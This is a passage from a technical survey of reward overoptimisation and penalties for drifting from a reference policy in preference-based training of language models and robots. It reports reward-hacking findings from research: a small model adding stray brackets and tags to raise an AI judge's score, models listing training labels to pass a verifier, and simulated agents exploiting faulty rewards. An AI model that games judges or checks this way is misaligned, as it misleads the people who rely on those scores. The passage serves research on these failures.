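$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

They then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a labelled pair is

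$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose people prefer the good answer to the adequate one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The reference policy gives 0.65 good answers for every adequate one. DPO fits the labels when the trained policy's ratio reaches 1.77 with $\beta = 1$, or 0.91 with $\beta = 3$. The same preferences therefore move the policy less when $\beta$ is larger.

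As with an ordinary reward model, unanimous labels would push the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's up without limit, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss also depends only on this ratio, so it wouldn't change if both answers became a thousand times less likely and nonsense replaced them. Lambert describes a variant that discourages this by adding a term for the probability of the preferred answer.

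In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But Ackermann and colleagues later compared DPO with reinforcement learning under a tuned KL penalty, using four small models that summarised online posts. Reinforcement learning did better each time, by 0.5 to 16 percentage points.

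### When the reward model makes rare but enormous errors

An earlier example showed that, for any fixed penalty weight, some reward error defeats it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a class of such errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if learned rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

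The policy in their proof behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but gets an extremely high learned reward on rare occasions. For example, suppose the reference policy's learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed, or $e^{-t}$, which is not. Raising that probability to $10/t$ adds at least about 10 to the average learned reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

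| Threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a penalty weight above 1 makes the penalty exceed the gain in learned reward. With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain remains, so no weight is large enough. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true return stays close to the reference's, because the two policies nearly always behave alike. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this combination of a huge learned reward and no real improvement.

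They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit. The independence condition is strict. In one of their counterexamples, the learned reward is correct on average at every level of quality, but noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come from mediocre outputs with errors that happen to raise their scores, so selecting ever higher scores ends with no gain in quality.

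Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although one result on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more exploitable strings, but this evidence suggests heavy tails were not the problem with these models. Kwa and colleagues think the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

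A reward with fixed limits can't be heavy-tailed, so PEBBLE's limit of −1 to 1 per step rules out the catastrophic case in episodes of fixed length. It doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimisation, as the feeding robot showed. Limits can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses because its rewards have been clipped.

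### Penalising changed actions or changed states

A chatbot that gives a single answer takes only one action, but a robot's action affects the state it acts in next, so small changes can build up. Suppose a reference policy moves a gripper sideways at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 mm per step. A new policy has the same spread but an average of 1 mm to the right. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, however, the new policy's gripper is on average a metre further to the right, and the KL divergence between the two distributions of final positions is 5.

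Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise changes from the reference policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. They use a simulated diabetes patient to show how small changes in actions can lead to very different states. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the learned policy gives slightly less of it than the reference does. The doses look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

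They also replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the square of $s$, Bakshi and Bose's measure of how much the new policy changes the frequency of each outcome. It rises much faster than KL when a rare outcome becomes common. In the example with three answers, $\beta = 1$ gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 21.6. The $\chi^2$ divergence is also large for the heavy-tailed trick in the first row of the table above, at about 100,000.

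Let $r$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards across the reference's behaviour, and let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be their standard deviations there. If $r$ is positive and the new policy does nothing that the reference never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{learned gain}}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

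In the example with three answers, $r$ is about 0.51. At $\beta = 3$ the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.026, and the actual gain is 0.030. At $\beta = 1$ the lower bound is −0.61, so the formula doesn't guarantee a gain, and the true return falls. Like Bakshi and Bose's guarantee, this one needs information about the true reward, here the correlation $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that when actions affect later states, almost all penalties on action probabilities alone cannot give such a guarantee.

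The experiments covered three control problems, a small grid world, and a language model. In the traffic task, a few automated cars influence motorway traffic, and the faulty reward is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the motorway traffic moved faster. In the pandemic task, the faulty reward ignores the political damage caused by restrictions. In the grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

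| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The difference was clearest in the glucose task, where the policy trained with a penalty on actions did about as well as the reference policy, while the one trained with a penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, penalising actions already worked well. In the pandemic task, even the better penalty achieved only about 11% of the available improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for the language model, and changing only the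 divergence made little difference. $\chi^2$ scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for KL.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding those weights required the true reward. The occupancy penalty is also harder to compute because it requires training an extra network to distinguish the states and actions of the new policy from those of the reference, and that network can make mistakes. In the traffic task, a version that penalised only changes in visited states did hardly better than the reference.

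### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

A penalty that holds a policy near its starting point also limits what it can learn. In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues proposed penalising the size of the training gradient instead:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

$J$ is the average learned reward, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the parameters would greatly reduce the learned reward. If the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs, a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error.

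The program computes the penalty by comparing the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient slightly further along. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

*Reference resets* are an indirect way to achieve the same goal. The program keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference with the current policy. Lowering $\beta$ did not match the results of resets, although in theory resets should only weaken the penalty. Three full rounds with $\beta = 3$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta = 1$, so in the earlier example the nonsense answer would be back at 47%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the later part of each round, when the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region. In their summarisation tests, resets raised the win rate of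 a one-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%, but did not help one of the other three models.

They also trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a small language model acting as judge. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
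|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to add stray brackets and formatting tags that raised the judge's score, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The KL penalty prevented the most severe forms of this behaviour in the larger model, and gradient regularisation worked better for both models. The models in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

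The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which suits many robot policies better than it does language models. It also assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, which is often false when physical contact is involved. For example, a slightly weaker grip can make a robot drop a cup. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a broad, flat region where the reward is wrong everywhere.

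### Whether to keep the penalty when rewards are verifiable

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained language models with *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. An unusual answer doesn't by itself make such a check less accurate, which weakens one of the main reasons for the KL penalty. GRPO, the most widely used algorithm for this training, originally included the penalty, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

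Language model teams in 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams removed it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mostly sets $\beta$ to zero. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, the best strength depends on the subject, and a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

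Where developers keep the penalty, they usually make it small. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a weight of 0.001 preserved the model's ability, but a weight of 0.1 lowered performance by more than five percentage points. At the optimum, a weight of 0.001 would let training multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, which is effectively no restraint, so a penalty this small can matter only by changing the course of training.

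*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, used the penalty to preserve exploration, not to protect against a wrong reward. Without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs, measured by entropy, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. With a penalty weight that started at 0.005 and dropped to zero by step 80, accuracy kept rising for much longer.

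Even without the penalty, training constrains the policy somewhat. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that a single update of this kind of reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to its previous version. Lambert reports related experiments in which models trained with reinforcement learning tended to stay near the original model and lost less of their earlier abilities than models trained on example answers. Neither result establishes a limit on how far a policy can drift over thousands of updates that optimise a flawed reward.

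Automatic checks can be flawed too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but learned to list each example's label instead. These lists passed the check because it tested only those examples.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what any regulariser can guarantee in this situation. Suppose a check accepts two kinds of answer, one right and one wrong. If the right answers were wrong and the wrong ones right, the rewards, the gradients and the distance from the reference would all be the same, so a KL penalty or a gradient penalty would produce the same update. An update that reduces wrong answers in one case must therefore reduce right answers in the other. These penalties can still work well on particular tasks, as they did in the mathematics tests, but a guarantee needs extra information about which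 answers are correct. Moya and colleagues obtained this information by auditing some of the accepted answers, which reversed a decline in a language model's correctness.

Many of the rewards used on real robots come from trained success classifiers or video models. Even when their output is a simple pass or fail, these are more like a language-model judge than a fixed rule. The argument for dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference policy when rewards are verifiable therefore doesn't apply to a robot whose success detector can count opening the wrong drawer as a success.

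## Reference policies and human corrections on real robots

Chakraborty and colleagues regularise the reward in REBEL because they see no stable pretrained policy for a robot to stay near. That was true of their own experiments. REBEL's simulated walkers learn from scratch, apart from PEBBLE's exploration phase. The policy from that phase is a poor reference because it does nothing useful. In the extreme case of a reference that chooses every action equally often,

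$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{uniform}}) = \text{constant} - \text{entropy of } \pi$$

so a penalty on this divergence only encourages varied actions, and SAC already has a bonus for those. Robots trained with SAC from scratch therefore have a reference policy in a formal sense, but one that contains no information about the task.

A useful reference policy needs a record of competent behaviour, which exists for some robots. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) obtained reference policies for simulated runners, including a version of Walker, by copying high-scoring behaviour from stored data. For manipulation, vision-language-action models such as RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) have been trained on large collections of demonstrations. The claim that robots lack a reference policy is true of robots trained from scratch, but not of robotics in general.

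### DIPPER: regularising subgoals without a reference

Three of REBEL's researchers also worked on two later papers that repeat the claim that good pretrained reference policies are usually unavailable in robotics: *Hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) and *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). By 2026 that claim was hard to defend for manipulation.

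Their method, which they call DIPPER in the 2026 paper, splits the robot's policy in two. A high-level policy sets subgoals, such as a position for the gripper, and a low-level policy has a fixed number of steps to reach each one. The low-level policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The high-level policy learns from comparisons, using a form of DPO with no reference policy. (This is equivalent to a reference that picks every subgoal equally often, since equal probabilities cancel in the DPO loss.)

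A penalty on subgoals that the low-level policy handles badly takes the place of the reference. Let $V(g)$ be the low-level policy's value when it pursues subgoal $g$, and $V^*(g)$ the value that the best possible low-level policy would achieve. For a preferred subgoal $g_1$ and a rejected one $g_2$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(g_1)}{\pi(g_2)} - \lambda\big[(V(g_1) - V^*(g_1)) - (V(g_2) - V^*(g_2))\big]\Big)$$

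and the full version adds up these terms over a sequence of subgoals. Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 1 and the labels imply a gap of 2. If the low-level policy is equally good at both subgoals, the high-level policy learns to choose $g_1$ about 7.4 times as often as $g_2$. If the low-level policy falls short by 1 on $g_1$ and is perfect on $g_2$, the ratio drops to 2.7.

DIPPER thus keeps both values in the bilevel penalty, while REBEL drops one. The drawback of keeping both is that the penalty disappears for impossible subgoals, because no policy can reach them and so $V$ and $V^*$ are both about zero. The penalty therefore discourages only subgoals that the low-level policy could reach but has not yet mastered. Penalising a low $V$ on its own would also discourage the impossible ones.

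Singh and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over rival methods on maze navigation, picking and placing, pushing and a kitchen benchmark. In the 2024 version, a program generated the preference labels from the task's success signal because human feedback was hard to obtain. Their additional measurements concern unstable training and infeasible subgoals and are not evidence about overoptimisation of a reward learned from people.

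### A vision-language-action model as the reference

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained reference policy. They fine-tune OpenVLA on expert demonstrations, then let the robot work while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets into difficulty. The program labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable.

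Their method, HAPO, learns from these single labels because DPO's pairs are hard to collect on a robot. A language model can write two answers to one prompt, but once a robot has knocked a part over, nobody can restore the scene exactly to see what another action would have done. HAPO adapts KTO, a language-model method that needs only good and bad examples. It defines the reward of an action as $r = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, writes $z$ for the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference, and maximises

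$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) \;\text{ for desirable actions}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) \;\text{ for undesirable ones}$$

Xia and colleagues describe $z$ as a penalty for moving away from the reference, but it acts less directly than an ordinary KL penalty. A larger $z$ lowers the score for desirable actions and raises it for undesirable ones, and the two effects cancel when the weights are equal and $r = z$. Much of the restraint comes from the shape of $\sigma$, whose slope falls from 0.25 at $r = z$ to 0.007 when $r$ exceeds $z$ by 5. Making a good action much more than a hundred times as likely as before therefore gains little. The current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, as with reference resets in language models, so nothing limits the total change over many rounds.

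Anyone reimplementing HAPO should also check the sign in its algorithm listing. The text correctly minimises the negative of the score above, but the listing maximises it, which would train the robot to repeat its mistakes.

The main tests used four tasks from RoboMimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with 50 corrected runs per task. In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues changed object positions, backgrounds or textures, fine-tuned the model on 20 corrected runs and 20 old demonstrations, and then tested it on the original scenes to see what it had forgotten. These are average success rates:

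| Further training | Uses a reference | Four tasks | Original scenes after adapting to changed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| DAgger (imitates all the data) | No | 39.0% | 30.7% |
| Sirius (imitates, with more weight on corrections) | No | 39.5% | 28.0% |
| DPO | Yes | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| TPO (compares stretches of behaviour) | Yes | 41.5% | 35.3% |
| KTO | Yes | 44.5% | 39.3% |
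| HAPO | Yes | 48.0% | 45.3% |

(The paper prints 43.5% for KTO on the four tasks, but its figures for the individual tasks average 44.5%.)

The last column supports the idea that a reference protects earlier skills. Imitation lost 9 to 11 points, while the methods with a reference ranged from a loss of 6 to a gain of 6. But the methods also differ in how they use failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. The samples are also small, with 50 trials per task, so the margin of error on HAPO's 7.5-point gain in the four tasks is nearly 10 points.

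On a real arm that had to fit a square block onto a peg, 20 corrected runs raised success from 13 to 17 out of 20 trials. In trials where the team had moved the peg, success rose from 5 to 11 out of 20. HAPO also raised the success rate of a second model, π0-FAST, from 68% to 76% on one simulated task and from 64% to 74% on another. HAPO has no separate reward model, but training could still exploit the labels if the ten-step rule marks the wrong actions as bad. The experiments measure only task success, which wouldn't reveal this on its own.

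Fine-tuning can also remove abilities that success rates don't measure. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, first trained a model to follow instructions about how to do a task, such as whether to grasp an object high or low. On two new simulated tasks, the model followed these instructions in 80% and 88% of trials, though it often failed at the task itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations of the new tasks improved task success but cut instruction-following to 52% and 50%, about the rate expected by chance with two options.

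They fixed this by having a frozen copy of the earlier model label each new demonstration with the style it showed. They then fine-tuned with those labels in the instructions, without penalising the policy. The resulting model followed the instructions in 83% and 90% of trials. On a real UR5e arm, across two new tasks, it did so in 92.5% of trials, against 52.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. This is supervised training, but the lesson probably carries over to reinforcement learning. A reference model can preserve an ability by supplying information that the new data lack, which a penalty on distance from that model does only indirectly.

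### Why KL penalties transfer badly to robot actions

Many robot policies output an average action and a spread around it, usually as a normal distribution. If the trained policy and the reference have the same spread $\sigma$ and their averages differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the average motion differs from the reference by 0.1, the divergence is 0.02 at a spread of 0.5 and 2 at a spread of 0.05, so the same change incurs a penalty a hundred times larger. For an arm with six such actions, the totals are 0.12 and 12. A penalty weight that suits an imprecise reference can therefore stop the policy from moving away from a precise one at all.

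The penalty also discourages precision. Suppose the reference has a spread of 0.5 and the trained policy narrows to 0.05 around the same average action. The KL divergence is then about 1.8. Shifting the average by 0.1 as well adds only 0.02, so in this example the penalty for narrowing is about ninety times the penalty for shifting the average.

Liu and colleagues point out the same difficulty for preference losses that, like DPO's, use log-probabilities to compare two actions under the policy. As training narrows the policy's spread $\sigma$, the factor $1/\sigma^2$ dominates the comparison and the gradients become unstable, so Liu and colleagues measure the distance between actions directly.

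OpenVLA avoids normal distributions by converting each action into tokens, but a KL penalty on tokens does not depend on how close two motions are. If the reference policy nearly always moves the gripper 10 mm, switching to 11 mm can incur as large a penalty as switching to 50 mm, because these distances correspond to different tokens.

HAPO compensates for this in its weights. It calculates how far each predicted motion is from the recorded one and divides that error by the total for the batch to get a share $w$. The weights are then

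$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}$$

The weights are larger for desirable actions that the policy is far from reproducing and for undesirable actions that it is close to reproducing. KTO without these weights scored 3.5 points lower on the four tasks, too small a difference to be conclusive. Xia and colleagues tested only models that produce action tokens one after another, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for models that generate motions by gradually removing noise.

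Missing preference pairs are harder to replace. To try DPO, Xia and colleagues created rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. DPO scored lowest on the four tasks, which they attribute to the lack of real mistakes in the data. Even with good pairs, a penalty on individual actions would miss small changes that accumulate over many steps.

### Two ways to read an operator's correction

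When an operator takes over, the program can record both the operator's action and the one the policy proposed for the same state. This gives a preference pair without extra labelling. But the robot never executes the rejected action, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

PACT, by Liu and colleagues, and OHP-RL, by Mo and colleagues, use such pairs in reinforcement learning on real robot arms. Neither method needs a pretrained reference policy. The reward is a success signal at the end of a run, and the corrections influence the policy near the states where people intervened.

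PACT addresses a flaw in training with human rescues. If the robot makes a mistake, the operator corrects it and the run succeeds, then the critic gives some credit for the success to the mistake. To find the mistake, PACT uses a small network trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. When estimated progress falls before a takeover, the program marks that stretch of the run as suspect. It then compares the critic's values for the two actions at the takeover:

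$$A = \max\big(Q(\text{policy's action}) - Q(\text{operator's action}),\, 0\big)$$

If the critic scores the policy's action 0.7 and the operator's 0.5, $A$ is 0.2. PACT subtracts 0.2 from the critic's training target at the end of the suspect stretch and progressively less at earlier steps, down to 0.01 at the start. If the critic scores the operator's action higher, the target stays the same.

OHP-RL uses the same two values to train a *gate*, a network that sets how strongly to pull the policy towards the operator's action in each state. At takeover states, the gate's target is $\sigma(Q(\text{operator's action}) - Q(\text{policy's action}))$. If the operator's action has a value of 0.5 and the policy's action 0.7, the target is 0.45, and with the values reversed it is 0.55. OHP-RL therefore reduces the guidance when the critic gives the policy's action the higher value, whereas PACT treats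 this as an error in the critic.

PACT's interpretation is better when operators are reliable and the critic is still poor, as is likely early in training, while OHP-RL's is better once the policy has surpassed the person correcting it. But OHP-RL's gate depends on a critic that may overrate the mistakes people are trying to correct. With a reward of at most 1, the two values can hardly differ by more than 1, so the gate's target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. This limits the damage from a bad critic, but the pull never disappears at states where someone intervened. A separate loss pushes the gate towards zero at other states so that corrections don't spread to them.

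The methods also differ in how they push the policy away from the rejected action. Suppose the operator chose 0 and the policy proposed 0.5 along one direction of movement.

- PACT's preference loss is the squared distance to the operator's action plus one over the squared distance to the rejected action. It is lowest at about −0.65, well past what the operator did.
- OHP-RL's loss is the distance to the operator's action minus the distance to the rejected action. It is lowest at 0 and stays equally low beyond that, so it neither encourages overshooting nor corrects it.

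In full training, the critic and other corrections can counteract PACT's overshoot. The loss helped on an insertion task, where removing it lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 80% and raised the share of steps under human control from 32.5% to 45%. Removing the critic correction instead lowered success to 60%.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a Galaxea A1X arm. Average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%, and training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Success rose most on moving a part from one peg to another, from 10% to 62.5%.

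They also compared the critic's values with the discounted success signal that followed in runs with a rescue, to check for overestimation. On the suspect stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task. PACT's underestimated by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks. The comparison is unfavourable to PACT because the measured return includes the operator's rescue, which wouldn't be available if the policy worked alone. PACT evidently makes the critic more cautious, but these figures don't show that it makes the critic more accurate, and they don't measure faults in the reward.

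Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a Franka arm, with a trained image classifier deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. One of its rivals, SILRI, trains a second policy to imitate the corrections and penalises the robot's policy for leaving it. In effect, SILRI builds its own reference policy from the operator's actions. These are success rates without human help:

| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
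|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, the team also tried less helpful corrections that moved the arm to a safe area but not towards the goal. SILRI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A reference policy that imitates people's corrections also imitates the unhelpful ones.

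The strength of the pull mattered in the bell task, where success fell to 76% with a constant gate of 0.5, although the learned gate also averaged about 0.5. The learned gate was strongest close to the bell, which a sideways approach could tip over. With only the corrections and no success reward, the arm succeeded in 34% of attempts.

None of this measures reward overoptimisation. To detect it, someone would have to compare the success classifier's verdicts with independent judgements throughout training.

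### Asking for a high score instead of penalising distance

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (FPL; Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from human preferences without a KL penalty. People watch two full-length videos and compare them on qualities they name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. A single reward model learns from these comparisons to score a run on any named quality. The policy then learns to imitate all the stored runs, good and bad, with each run's scores as part of its input. To get good behaviour from the trained policy, the operator sets the input scores high.

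Bayes' rule shows why this still keeps the policy near known behaviour. If $z$ stands for the requested scores and training is perfect,

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(z \mid s, a)}{p(z \mid s)}$$

This has the same form as the solution with a KL penalty. The average behaviour in the stored data is the reference, and a measure of how likely an action is to lead to the requested scores replaces the factor $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. An action that never occurs in the data still has zero probability.

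Real networks generalise, so the limit is not strict. In one simulated task, an arm had to place a nut on a peg. The demonstrations were fast for the left peg and slow for the right one, but the FPL policy learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration. This was the desired result, but it also shows that the policy can combine behaviours in ways nobody demonstrated. The operator has to request scores that are high enough to be useful but not so high that the policy has no relevant training data. Choosing these scores replaces choosing a penalty weight, and Torne and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

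On a Franka arm, the team tested placing a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. In 20 trials per method on each task, FPL's success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. Policies trained only on success or failure learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, a fault that a success signal doesn't penalise.

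The simulated results help to separate the possible causes. On a task that involved arranging two objects, FPL succeeded in 84% of trials, while a policy trained by weighted regression with the same reward model, averaged over all qualities, succeeded in 18%, so the training method mattered a great deal. A version with a single overall preference and the same number of labels reached 79%, too close to FPL to show that separate qualities helped on this task. They clearly helped on the nut task, where throughput was 1.19 with separate qualities and 0.73 with a single preference.

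A related method also does without the separate qualities. As Torne and colleagues describe it, Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 model (2025) learns a value function from successes, failures and the time remaining, and conditions the policy on whether an action is better than expected. Torne and colleagues' own version succeeded in 17% of trials on the arrangement task. They explain that complete successes were too rare in the stored data for the policy to learn much from them, which would be less of a problem for a stronger starting model.

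For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and produced 1,477 labels on 41 named qualities. Each label took about half as long as a single overall judgement, but each pair needed five, so labelling a pair took roughly two and a half times as long. Torne and colleagues argue that combining all the qualities into one number makes reward hacking more likely. This is plausible, because a high score for speed could hide a low score for care in the combined number, but they report no test of how the learned scores and people's judgements diverge under further optimisation.

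### When the reference policy is unsafe

Keeping a policy near a reference also preserves the reference's faults. In PREFINE, Verma and colleagues start from policies that earn a high reward but break safety limits, and use comparisons to make them safer. They test this on 12 simulated tasks, including running under a speed limit. A program labels each run safe if its total safety cost is below a threshold. Training uses 100 safe runs and only 20 unsafe ones, because unsafe data are hard to collect on real machines.

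To get pairs without resetting a scene, PREFINE takes a state from a stored run and samples an alternative action from the current policy, without executing it. For a safe run, the stored action counts as better than the sampled one, and for an unsafe run it counts as worse. The pairs go into the DPO loss, along with a term that imitates the safe runs:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe runs}}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

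The labels assume that the stored safe actions are better than the policy's own proposals. This assumption becomes less reliable as training succeeds, because a safe policy will often propose actions that are just as good. The imitation term is meant to limit the harm from the resulting wrong labels. It also keeps the safe actions from becoming rare, which DPO alone would allow.

The reference policies had an average cost of about 5.7 across the 12 tasks, on a scale where the safety limit is 1. PREFINE reduced this to about 0.4 and met the limit on all but one task. Imitating the safe runs without comparisons left the average at 2.1, so the comparisons contributed to the reduction.

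Verma and colleagues' method loses a substantial amount of reward. The average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, about a quarter, and on one ball-rolling task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Verma and colleagues describe the loss as small and the performance as expert-level, but their results support neither description. The loss may still be worth accepting for a dangerous robot.

Without the imitation term, the task reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps, although the safety cost fell even further. This comes closest to showing overoptimisation of the experiments with these six methods, because the policy kept improving on what the labels measured while it got worse at the task. However, the labels ranked runs only by safety, so the failure came from what they left out rather than from errors in a reward model. Verma and colleagues also don't plot the preference objective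 next to the true reward and cost.

### Language models and robots compared

The columns below differ mainly in what training starts from. A pretrained robot, like a language model, has a reference policy, but its labels are more expensive and its mistakes are more serious.

| | Language models | Robots trained from scratch | Pretrained robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference available | A model trained on text and example answers | Only a random or exploring policy | A vision-language-action model fine-tuned on demonstrations |
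| What developers regularise | Mainly the policy, with a KL penalty | The reward model, the critic or the variety of actions | The policy, through a reference model or stored behaviour |
| Cost of a label | Reading and comparing two answers | Three to five seconds per pair of short clips, or almost nothing with a simulated teacher | An operator's attention during whole runs, or the comparison of full-length videos |
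| Cost of an error | A bad answer, which a reader may catch in time | Computing time, as long as training stays in a simulator | A failed run, a broken object or, with a strong arm, an injury |
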